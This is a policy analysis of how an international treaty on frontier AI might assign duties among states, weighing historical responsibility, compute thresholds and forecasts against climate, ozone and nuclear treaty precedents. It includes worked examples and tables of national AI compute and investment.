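### What latecomers give up

If the treaty bans all new training runs above a certain size, the limit is the same for everyone. But A's companies did several larger runs before the treaty existed, and they keep the models, the customers and the experienced engineers. B has to accept a limit that A did not face during those earlier runs.

A might still lose part of its lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that developers under such a cap would go on improving their data and algorithms. A's lead from larger runs would shrink as B reached the cap, but its lead from better methods might last much longer.

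States that have not reached the frontier could lose security as well as sales. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They think states without their own frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. A state that buys foreign systems risks having the supplier copy its data or cut off its service, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. A cap that such states could never exceed might make that choice permanent. A can correctly reply that the cap protects everyone from dangerous systems, but A gets that protection and also keeps its advantage.

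Giving latecomers more time works badly for AI, though it is an obvious remedy in climate policy and even Posner and Weisbach found it plausible for developing countries, as Farber notes. A few more years of emissions from a small economy add only slightly to warming, whereas a single dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe. B would do better to ask for guaranteed access to A's models or a vote on when the cap should change. It could also ask that A stop using any model trained above the cap. A would find that very expensive, which shows how much an "equal" limit on new training favours it.

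Another concern is that states have a reason to build quickly if they expect a treaty to let them keep whatever they have built. Posner and Weisbach suggested that the Bush administration might have secretly planned to raise American emissions to win concessions in a later treaty. Farber calls this fanciful and says they gave no evidence, but the incentive exists whether or not anyone acted on it. If drafters set each state's limit at the size of its largest past run, a government that heard about the talks could double its limit by rushing to finish a single run twice that size. A single cap for all states removes this incentive, but early movers still keep what they gained before it took effect, which might encourage developers of the next dangerous technology to move early too. It is hard to say how much this would influence them, since people who start a new technology rarely expect a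 treaty about it.

### How a capability trigger works

Drafters could list the states that have special duties, as some older treaties do. Or they could name no states and write a trigger, which consists of a threshold, a way to measure whether a state has crossed it, and rules for when the duties start and end.

For example, the threshold might be a training run of 10^26 operations. Developers would report planned runs to their government, which would inform the treaty body. When a company in B planned its first run above the threshold, B would have to pass a testing law and admit inspectors before the run could begin. B's duty would lapse if nobody there trained or operated such a model for three years. With a fixed list, B would have no duties until the members agreed to add it, and A would stay on the list even if all its AI companies had closed. The advantage of a list is that it requires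 no measurement.

Measurement is difficult because what matters is a system's capabilities, which developers often discover only after training it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments therefore use training compute as a proxy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes leading developers' own safety frameworks, in which capability thresholds trigger stronger controls, but a treaty would need tests that rival governments trusted. Compute is easier to count, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on figures that companies report themselves. Existing thresholds also ignore the computation used to run a model, which can partly make up for a smaller training run, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes. B could therefore have a frontier system and still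 be below the threshold.

Drafters also have to decide whether the threshold should change over time. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a fixed threshold will cover more and more states. Belfield says governments intend to raise their thresholds over time so that they affect only a few systems. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adjusts automatically because it covers systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

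A fixed threshold and a moving one can give opposite results. Suppose state B's largest training run is an eighth the size of state A's. If training runs double in size every six months, B is 18 months behind. If the threshold stays at A's current level, B will cross it in 18 months. If the threshold covers only states within a year of the leader, B will have no duties as long as it stays 18 months behind, even though its systems will soon be as powerful as the ones that gave A its duties. A moving threshold measures how far a state is behind the leader, not how powerful its systems are. This makes sense if hospitals, banks and governments improve their defences as fast as AI improves. Otherwise, it leaves some dangerous systems uncovered.

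Ending a duty is harder than starting one, because engineers don't forget how to build a system when their company closes. Finke says the conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits should reflect the real level of risk and be easy to verify, two aims that often conflict. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition, whatever its purpose. If B's duty lapsed when no frontier company had its headquarters there, a company might move its headquarters but leave its engineers behind.

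Joint projects raise a similar problem. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized states pool their computers, researchers and data to reach a frontier none could reach alone. If five states each supplied a fifth of the computing power for a run just above the threshold, each could claim to have stayed well below it, so the treaty would have to count the whole run against each of them.

### Duties based on forecasts

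If a state's duties start only when it crosses a capability threshold, its government may have no testing law or trained inspectors when it needs them. Waiting could also be dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets caps in advance partly because developers might otherwise irreversibly cross a dangerous threshold that nobody foresaw. Both risks are reasons to base some duties on what a state will probably be able to build.

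But forecasts of AI progress can be wrong. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models.

Errors like this matter when a treaty body plans ahead. Suppose the threshold is a score of 170 on such a scale, B's best model scores 149, and B has been gaining 14 points a year. At that rate, B will cross the threshold in 18 months. It will take about 13 months if progress speeds up to 20 points a year, and more than two and a half years if progress slows to 8. An inspection team that needs 15 months to set up would be ready in time at the two slower rates but not at the fastest.

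Politics can affect what a state will be able to build as much as engineering does. Export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips, and Belfield describes a possible treaty that would let only states with a certified system of AI regulation import them. A forecast made before such a rule took effect could be badly wrong afterwards. The states that control chips would also have some control over which states ever acquired duties, and one state might exaggerate another's prospects so that the other's duties began sooner.

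Whether a mid-sized state will reach the frontier depends largely on money. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, so forecasting whether such a state will get there requires predicting whether its parliament will pay about thirteen times as much.

A wrong forecast does far more harm under some duties than others. If forecasters wrongly expect a state to reach the frontier and the treaty makes it draft a testing law, some officials waste time. If the treaty stops the state from buying chips, it loses computers that it might have used for medical research. Forecasts are therefore a reasonable basis for duties to prepare and report, but a poor one for caps and large charges.

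Drafters could base stricter duties on steps a state has already taken, such as starting to build a data centre large enough for a training run above the threshold. Finke cites a frontier data centre built in about four months and a planned gigawatt-scale one that will take twelve months. The warning might therefore be short, but it would depend on something inspectors can see. This will work as long as frontier training needs very large data centres.

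### What each basis encourages

The expectation of a charge can affect what A does now, even though no charge can change what A did in 2020. Young accepts that penalties for past wrongs often serve to deter new ones. Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a training run that would bring its country $5 billion and impose $8 billion of expected harm on others. If it were certain to pay for that harm later, it would refuse. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that it will ever have to pay under a treaty, the expected charge is $2.4 billion and it will go ahead. The expected charge exceeds the gain only if that chance is above 62.5%.

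Rich countries rejected liability for past emissions in 1992, so a government today might reasonably think a treaty is very unlikely to assign duties based on past AI training. Negotiators could make this more likely by agreeing now on a date from which all frontier training will count, even if they decide later how much it will count. States could not then claim they didn't know the rule, and those ahead in AI would have less to gain from delaying the treaty.

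A fee on each new training run gives a more direct incentive. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* argues on economic grounds that people who don't pay for accidents do too much of a risky activity, even when they are careful, because they continue until more of it no longer benefits them. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution may still train too many dangerous models if other people bear the remaining risk.

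A charge on capability may also slow dangerous work, since a state could avoid it by staying below the threshold. But a state could also avoid it by hiding its capability. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a state $400 million a year. If inspectors have a 25% chance of finding a secret programme in any year, the penalty has to exceed $1.6 billion for hiding to cost more than paying the charge, on average. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become harder as developers need less computing power to build dangerous systems, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. Charges based on past training have a milder version of this problem. Developers might lose their old records, but they can't hide models they released to the public.

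A plain capability charge also has a serious gap. A state with excellent safeguards owes as much as a reckless one, so the charge doesn't reward care. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies already spend too little on safety research, partly because they pay for it upfront while much of the benefit goes to others. A discount for good safeguards would help if members could agree on how to judge those safeguards.

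Charges based on forecasts give states a reason to keep their plans secret. If being a future AI power also brought a seat on the treaty's council, some states would exaggerate their plans instead.

Beneficiary-pays discourages AI use, including for purposes nearly everyone supports, such as finding new medicines. At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1% of revenue, this effect would be tiny, and companies would probably put more effort into recording their sales in countries outside the treaty. Under ability-to-pay, a state owes almost the same whether or not it builds frontier systems, so it has no reason to hide them or make them safer.

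## How much does the choice change what each state owes?

The choice between these bases would matter less if they all assigned each state a similar share of the duties. Any difference between State A's share and State B's has to come from their past AI development. A treaty that counts past development needs a way to convert years of it into a percentage.

### A formula for historical share

A state's historical share is its part of everything that all states have contributed since a chosen start date, with older contributions counted at a discount:

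historical share = sum of (the state's contribution in each year × d^age) ÷ sum of (the world's contribution in each year × d^age)

Here "age" is how many years ago the contribution happened, and d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If d is 1, every year since the start date counts equally. If d is 0.5, a contribution counts for half after one year and a quarter after two. If d is 0, only the present year counts.

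The discount determines how much past AI activity still counts. In Neumayer's sum, the atmosphere determines this, because old emissions stop counting once they leave the air. No physical process sets the rate for AI. Drafters who worry mostly about models in use, which developers replace every year or two, might pick 0.3, while those who worry about published research, which nobody can take back, would pick 1.

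They also have to decide what counts as a contribution. Training compute is the obvious candidate because outsiders can estimate it even when a developer won't disclose it.

### Why fast growth shrinks the past

Suppose the world's training compute has grown fourfold every year for a long time. If this year's total is 1, last year's was 1/4, the year before's was 1/16, and so on, which adds up to 1⅓. This year therefore accounts for 75% of all training compute in history. Compute used more than three years ago accounts for 1/64, or less than 2%.

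For any growth rate g, the latest year's share of the total is 1 − 1/g, and the share more than three years old is 1/g³. A discount has the same effect as faster growth, so fourfold growth with a discount factor of 0.5 gives the same shares as eightfold growth without a discount.

*Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Those figures describe the largest training runs, but a treaty might also count smaller ones, which may be growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

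| Yearly growth | What grows at about this rate | Part from the latest year | Part more than three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | A slow-growing pollutant | 2% | 94% |
| Twofold | (for comparison) | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power of new AI chips, since 2024 | 60% | 6.4% |
| Fourfold | Frontier training runs, low estimate | 75% | 1.6% |
| Fivefold | Frontier training runs, central estimate | 80% | 0.8% |

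Installed chips show the same pattern. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A chart in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, shows world capacity rising from 0.28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 17.1 million at the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The 2022 figure is 1.6% of the 2025 figure, though it is probably a little low because data for some chipmakers begin only in 2024.

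This makes the long argument over the date of the warnings about AI much less important. Ignorance may excuse what states did before that date. If drafters choose November 2023, and training compute has grown fivefold a year, the excused part is about 0.8% of all training compute to date. On a $1 billion bill, all the pioneers together would be disputing roughly $8 million.

### A pioneer with a falling share

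Suppose a pioneer's share of the world's training compute falls from 80% to 70%, 60% and 50% over four years, while the world's total quadruples each year. The world uses 1, 4, 16 and 64 units, or 85 in all, and the pioneer uses 0.8, 2.8, 9.6 and 32, or 45.2 in all. The pioneer's cumulative share is about 53%, barely above its 50% share in the final year. If the world's total had grown by 2% a year, as it might for a slow-growing pollutant, the cumulative share would be about 65%.

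On a $1 billion bill, then, counting all four years instead of only the last adds $32 million to what the pioneer owes with fourfold growth and $148 million with 2% growth. The details of the formula also matter much less when growth is fast:

| How the treaty counts the past | Pioneer's share, fourfold growth | Pioneer's share, 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All four years, equally | 53% | 65% |
| All four years, discount factor 0.5 | 51% | 57% |
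| Only the last two years | 52% | 55% |
| Only the final year | 50% | 50% |

The same arithmetic changes the comparison between A and B. If A has done ten yearly runs and B has done one, and all the runs are equally risky, A would owe 91% of a shared bill. Suppose instead that each year's run is four times the size of the last, risk is proportional to size, and B's run is as large as A's latest. A's ten runs together then carry only about 1⅓ times the risk of its latest one, so A would owe 57% and B 43%.

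That assumes a run with four times the computation adds four times the danger, which may greatly overstate the increase. If it adds only twice the danger, contributions double each year, and the pioneer whose share fell from 80% to 50% has a cumulative share of 57% instead of 53%.

Fast growth also means that a state's past training soon counts for little. If that pioneer stopped training while the rest of the world kept up fourfold growth, its cumulative share would fall from 53% to 21% after one year and to 6% after two. Some people will think this is right, since most of its old models would be out of use. But it would seem strange to anyone who thinks the pioneer owes something for starting the race.

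### Counting influence instead

Early work counts for much more if drafters measure influential models or research. The number of notable models has stopped growing, and if each year produces the same number, the pioneer's cumulative share is the average of its four yearly shares, 65%. The number of research papers is growing slowly, by roughly 9% a year. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. At that rate, 78% of all papers are more than three years old, so the November 2023 date would excuse most of the research instead of almost none of it.

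Counting every paper or model equally still understates the early ones, because later developers build on them. One way to allow for this is to have each year's developers keep half the credit for their work and pass half to the previous year's developers, who pass on half of what they receive, and so on. In the fourfold example, the first year's developers did 1 of the 85 units of computation but end up with 15 units of credit, and the pioneer's share rises from 53% to 61%. Passing back a larger fraction would raise it further, and there is no obvious way to determine the right fraction.

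In actual counts of notable models, the American share is also larger when earlier years are included. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that advanced the state of the art, were often cited or had historical significance, and Stanford HAI reports how many came from each organisation between 2014 and 2025. The twenty most prolific organisations produced 661, of which 560, or 85%, came from American organisations. Of the 89 models from 2025 that Stanford HAI credits to particular countries and territories, 50, or 56%, were American. By this measure, the United States would owe a much larger share under a treaty that counts past models than under one based on recent output.

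The trend in the counts is close to the one in the invented example. Fudan University gives the United States 61 models and China 15 in 2023, and 40 and 15 in 2024. With the 2025 figures of 50 and 30, the American share of the two countries' total fell from 80% to 73% to 63%. The American share for all three years together is 72% if each model counts equally. Weighting models by size would make it 65% if models grew fourfold each year and American and Chinese models from the same year were equally large.

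However, the records are still changing. The Next Web (2026) reports that China's count doubled from 15 to 30 in 2025, while Stanford HAI says that every major region released fewer models in 2025 than in 2024. Both can be true only if the 2024 count has risen since it was first published, which is likely because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. Under a treaty, what a government owes for 2024 could therefore rise years later because a researcher found an overlooked model, so members would have to close the record at some point.

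They would also need a rule for shared work. If a model has authors in three countries, Stanford HAI counts it once for each. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses the same list to estimate shares of training compute, and gives each country a third. It leaves out models without a compute estimate, so if a treaty did the same, a developer could reduce what its government owes by keeping enough secret to make an estimate impossible.

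The organisation tally begins in 2014, so it omits the image-recognition network that University of Toronto researchers built in 2012. Starting two years earlier would hardly change a plain count, but it could change Canada's share a lot if drafters weighted models by their influence. The tally also lists DeepMind's work under Google, so much of Britain's early contribution appears as American.

If research were the measure, China could even count as a pioneer. It leads the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. If credit followed the scientists' countries of origin, the duties would be spread over much of the world.

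A pioneer's historical share therefore depends on what counts as a contribution, and for AI this matters more than the start date or the discount. If the main danger comes from large, recent systems, contributions should be counted in compute, and earlier years will add little to the total. Counting influence makes more sense if the pioneers contributed mainly by showing everyone else how to build such systems, but this requires a way to measure influence.

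### Whose compute is it?

Even compute, which is easier to count, can belong to more than one country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies are headquartered with where their activities take place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its own companies and four on its territory.

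The choice has the same effect on data centres. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi and rents it to a French developer. The compute belongs to the United Arab Emirates if it is assigned by location, to the United States if by ownership, and to France if by use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Ownership doesn't necessarily determine use either, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

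For the United States, counting AI compute by location and by ownership gives similar figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute countries have acquired since 2022 is in the United States. Epoch AI also finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The full American share by ownership is higher than 71%, because that figure leaves out every other American owner. Some of the five companies' chips are abroad, so some other countries' shares must be lower by ownership than by location.

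China's share varies more with the method. It has about 10% of the compute acquired since 2022, including chips made in China. Its share of the number of chips is higher, about 18%, because many of its chips are less powerful models, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Abecassis and colleagues give China 15%, based on an older Epoch AI estimate for computing clusters in May 2025.

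Smuggling makes China's total compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If the estimate for the rest, about 1.3 million, is right, China's total could be from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million. A treaty that assigned duties by where chips are located would have to decide whether China owes anything for chips it denies having.

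### Eight states compared

The table below compares eight states on the main measures. A dash means missing data, not zero. Compute is counted in the state where it is located. The investment and AI-use figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and most of the data-centre plans come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, whose projections run to 2031.

| State | Notable models, 2014–25 (top 20 organisations) | Notable models, 2025 | AI compute acquired since 2022 (October 2026 estimate) | Private AI investment, 2025 (total for 2013–25) | People using generative AI (2026 edition) | UN share, 2025–27 | Announced data centres |
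|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 560 | 50 | 72% | $285.9bn ($757.3bn) | 28.3% | 22% | Stargate: $100bn to $500bn by 2029 (announced January 2025) |
| China | 84, including 10 from Hong Kong | 30, plus 1 from Hong Kong | about 10% | $12.4bn ($131.8bn) | – | 20.004% | – |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 1 | – | $5.9bn ($34.1bn) | – | – | Over 0.5 GW by 2031 |
| Canada | – | 1 | – | $4.3bn ($19.6bn) | – | – | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW |
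| France | – | 1 | – | $4.4bn ($15.6bn) | – | – | At least 1 GW by 2031 |
| India | – | – | – | $4.1bn ($15.4bn) | – | about 1.1% | 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | – ($4.2bn) | 54% | – | 5 GW |
| Kenya | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Compute figures for individual mid-sized states are scarce. Abecassis and colleagues give October 2025 totals of 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. These three figures add up to only about 8% of the world's capacity at the end of that year, so the ratios are more useful than the totals. The number of data centres is no substitute for compute figures, since Stanford HAI lists 523 in Britain and 449 in China in 2025, though China has far more computing power.

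The Emirates would owe almost nothing on a historical basis. Their companies have attracted $4.2 billion of private AI investment since 2013, about 0.5% of the American figure. But the data centres announced there total 5 GW, about a sixth of the 29.6 GW that powered all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Under a rule based on projected capability, the Emirates could be among the first states outside the United States and China to take on duties, although foreign companies might own or use much of that compute.

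Those plans may never be carried out. Europe 2031 assumes that developers will complete most announced projects, while Stargate's own figures range from $100 billion to $500 billion. The largest gap is China, which the Federal Reserve (2026) left out of a chart of planned computing clusters because there was too little information. A treaty that relied on public announcements could therefore miss the second-largest AI power.

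AI use gives yet another ranking. The United States ranks 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, and the Emirates' share is almost twice as high. But the United States has roughly 96 million users and the Emirates about 6 million. A beneficiary-pays charge would therefore depend on whether drafters counted users or compared rates of use. If they charged sellers instead, the United States would owe most of it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

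Counting past investment would raise China's share, even though China is the latecomer. Chinese companies received 4% of the two countries' combined private AI investment in 2025, but 15% of the total since 2013. The 15% leaves out Chinese government investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding that money would bring China's share to about 29%, if none of it is already in the private total.

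Kenya's row is empty because the sources that rank countries usually list only the leaders. Its historical and capability-based duties would probably be tiny on any measure. But if drafters wanted to charge for AI use or decide how much help Kenya should receive, someone would first have to collect the data.

### Dividing a $1 billion bill

If members divided a $1 billion fund by these measures alone, the United States and China (including Hong Kong) would owe very different amounts.

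| Basis | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2014–25 (top 20 organisations) | $847 million | $127 million | $26 million |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $829 million | $36 million | $135 million |
| AI compute by location, acquired since 2022 | $720 million | $100 million | $180 million |
| Notable models, 2025 | $562 million | $348 million | $90 million |
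| UN scale of assessments, 2025–27 | $220 million | $200 million | $580 million |

The American bill is almost four times as large on the most expensive basis as on the cheapest, and China's is almost ten times as large. The choice of whether to count past years explains only part of this. Counting notable models since 2014 instead of those from 2025 alone adds $285 million to the American bill, but counting past compute lowers it slightly. The Taiwanese report by 何 puts the American share of newly acquired compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, so a rule that counted only that period would charge the United States $780 million, compared with $720 million if it counted everything since 2022. In the earlier example, counting past years raised the pioneer's bill because the pioneer's share was falling, whereas the American share of compute has been rising.

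China would pay twice as much on the UN scale as it would based on its compute since 2022, which gives China, a latecomer, a financial reason for its emphasis on historical responsibility. The United States has an even stronger reason to prefer the UN scale, which would cut its bill by $500 million, though it may not be willing to pay at all.

The largest change is for states other than these two, which would pay $580 million on the UN scale but no more than $180 million on any of the AI measures in the table. Most of their governments have a strong reason to care whether the treaty counts AI development or national income, but little reason to care whether it counts compute from 2022 or only from this year.

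## What have earlier treaties and courts done with historical responsibility?

Governments have already had to choose between past conduct and present capability when assigning duties in treaties on the climate, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons. The climate treaties came closest to basing duties on what states had done in the past. The nuclear treaty instead gave a privileged status to the states that had built weapons first.

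### The climate lists

The 1992 climate convention assigns some duties to states it lists by name (United Nations, 1992). Every member must count its emissions and draw up a climate programme. The states in Annex I, which are the developed countries and the former communist states of Eastern Europe, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions. The original aim was to return those emissions to 1990 levels. The developed countries are also listed in Annex II, which requires them to help pay developing countries' costs.

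The convention's preamble says that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, but neither list was based on emissions figures. As Rajamani explains in *Untangling the Gordian knot* (2026), countries identified themselves as developed, and those that did roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

Turkey started on both Annex I and Annex II because it belonged to the OECD, although it emitted only 3.88 tonnes of greenhouse gas per person, compared with an Annex I average of 14.37. It joined the convention only in 2004, after the other members had agreed to take it off Annex II. It has also asked to leave Annex I, but is still on it. In its request, which the UNFCCC (2021) passed on to members, Turkey pointed out that four countries that had joined the OECD since 1992 were not on Annex I.

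Adding a country is no easier, because members can change the lists only with the approval of the state concerned. A state that had grown rich since 1992 therefore took on the stricter duties only if it wanted them. Several central European states, most of them formed in the break-up of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, agreed to join Annex I in 1997. UNFCCC decisions added Malta in 2009 and Cyprus in 2011, each at its own request. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 but stayed out of Annex I.

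The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for parties on the first list, namely 37 developed and formerly communist states and the European Union. Together they had to bring their average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 5% below 1990 levels. Developing countries had no targets. No other climate treaty has applied the division between early and late industrialisers so strictly.

But the 1990 baseline also favoured heavy polluters, because countries that had emitted more could keep emitting more even after making their required cuts. A country that emitted 14.37 tonnes per person could make a 5% cut and still emit 13.65 tonnes, about three and a half times what Turkey had emitted per person.

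The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, partly because China and India had no targets. Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Members agreed on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020. According to the court opinion published by the United Nations, the amendment that created this round took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

### What happened as China grew

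The figures below come from Lemmet's *After Belém, rebuilding Rio* (2026). Annex II is part of Annex I, so the first and last rows together cover the world.

| Group | Share of emissions, 1990 | Share of emissions, 2024 | Share of all emissions, 1850–2024 | Share of world income, 1990 | Share of world income, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I | 61% | 30% | 52% | 72% | 42% |
| Annex II only | 41% | 22% | 43% | 66% | 33% |
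| States on neither list | 39% | 70% | 48% | 28% | 58% |

The listed states' share of yearly emissions has halved. The two groups' total emissions since 1850 are now almost equal, so even a list based only on historical emissions would have to be different today. China's total since 1850 is about the same as Europe's, and its emissions per person are one and a half times the European Union's.

Totals for historical emissions depend on which gases and sources they include. Rajamani quotes an estimate from the UN's climate science panel that developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. Lemmet's figures also include other gases and deforestation, which raises poorer countries' share.

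China still counts as a developing country under the climate treaties and can receive money from international environmental funds. Lemmet finds that 24 countries outside Annex II are at least as rich per person as Greece, the poorest country in it. In 2024, when governments agreed on a new target of $300 billion a year in climate finance, China strongly resisted joining the donors. Lemmet is a former French ambassador for the environment and argues that Europe pays too much, so it isn't surprising that Lemmet wants more donors. But the present donor list would be hard to defend on grounds of either wealth or emissions.

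The list also determines who pays, but not how much. In 2020, Japan, Germany and France together provided 70% of the climate aid that governments gave directly to other governments. The United States, which has emitted more than any other country, gave little for its size.

### From lists to pledges

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments stopped relying on the lists. Each member now writes its own climate pledge every five years and must explain why it is fair. The agreement still says developed countries should take the lead, but it doesn't name them. Rajamani calls the approach to emissions "self-differentiation" and says states chose it partly to avoid the argument about how to share the burden, which they had never settled. A review every five years covers only whether the world as a whole is on course, so no treaty body decides whether one country's pledge is fair compared with another's.

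Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, while Kyoto's drafters never got such wide participation in binding targets. In exchange for wide membership, countries accepted weak control over what members do. Lemmet reports that a third of countries, including India, had submitted no new plan at the UN climate conference in Belém in 2025. The United States has left the agreement, rejoined it and left again.

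Lemmet points out that if the United States also leaves the 1992 convention, China will be the largest historical emitter among the remaining members. China has argued for more than thirty years that early emitters should do more, and it would then be the obvious country to ask for more. A latecomer that favours historical duties today may later have to bear them itself.

### What the court settled in 2025

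The International Court of Justice addressed this dispute in its advisory opinion of July 2025, which is not legally binding but carries considerable authority. The court's view that common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) takes account of historical emissions was a bigger step than it may seem, because neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement mentions historical responsibility. Rajamani found the phrase in only one decision by the treaties' parties, which the court did not cite. That decision came from a 2010 conference in Cancún, where the Mexican hosts wrote the final text themselves and offered it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

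The court also agreed with developed countries on an important point. In the opinion published by the United Nations, it said that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. It described states between the richest and the poorest that have developed a great deal since 1992, some of which now emit heavily and have the means to act. The legal standard of care rises with a state's capacity.

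In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster takes this to mean that a country's obligations can increase over time, and names China as the most obvious case, though the court did not name it. The Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin, objected that the middle group, 110 countries by her count, had no basis in the treaties and that the court had given no criteria for belonging to it. Rajamani agrees that the court gave no criteria but replies that the treaties have none for any other group either.

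### What the court avoided

The court did not say how much history should count. Its clearest statement is that the standard for judging a state's pledge under the Paris Agreement varies with the state's historical emissions and other factors. But states also have duties under customary law, which binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. When the court explained how much care customary law requires, it discussed states' capabilities at length but never said whether a long record of emissions raises the standard, an omission Rajamani calls "telling".

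The court said least about historical responsibility under customary law, which matters most for states outside the treaties. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement also leaves the rules under which its history most clearly counts. Frontier AI has no global treaty, so anyone who wanted to hold State A to a higher standard because of its early lead would have to rely on customary law. Rajamani also asks whether past contributions would count for any harm other than climate change, and the court did not answer that question.

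The court said that the climate treaties do not contain the polluter-pays principle and that the principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it. Drafters of an AI treaty who want A to pay as a contributor would have to write that into the text.

They would also need better records. Some governments argued that nobody could hold a single state responsible for a problem with so many causes. The court replied that science can establish each state's total contribution, past and present, and noted that the convention's members have had to report their emissions. No government has a comparable duty to report the training compute its developers have used, and existing estimates come from outside researchers.

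Two other gaps affect repair. The court did not decide when states' duties to protect the climate began, which any claim about old emissions would need to establish. Foster wonders whether they began when a prudent state would have acted despite scientific uncertainty. Applied to AI, that test could put the start of A's responsibility well before the warnings of 2023. The court also noted that governments have set up a fund for climate damage but don't base contributions to it on legal responsibility. Victims can therefore get help from the fund without anyone admitting a legal duty to provide it.

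Rajamani acted as a lawyer for Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that led the campaign for the opinion, and welcomes much of it. But Rajamani concludes that it may have limited effect inside the climate treaties, because members still decide for themselves what is fair. National courts might give it more weight. Dbouk, in the article that ReliefWeb republished, adds that the most vulnerable states need both arguments. They cite history when they ask for money, and present capability when they ask large emitters of every kind to cut emissions. A country like Kenya might well use both arguments in talks on AI.

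### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its *Article 5* (Ozone Secretariat) let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year.

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol based its cuts on what each country was using at the time, not on its past use. Suppose two developed countries each used one kilogram of CFCs per person in 1987, but one had used them for forty years and the other for five. Both would have had to make the same percentage cuts by the same dates. The drafters could have required more of the first country, because it would have put far more CFCs into the air, where they stay for decades.

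The threshold was generous to countries with large populations. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people in the late 1980s, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use. They used far less, but their use was growing and both stayed outside the treaty. They joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

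Developed members pay into this Multilateral Fund largely according to the UN scale of assessments, so their shares depend on income. They agree on a new total every three years, and in 2023 they set it at just under $1 billion, the largest up to then, according to IISD. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved about $111 million in July 2026 for work in 93 countries. An Ozone Secretariat document puts the need for 2027 to 2029 at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

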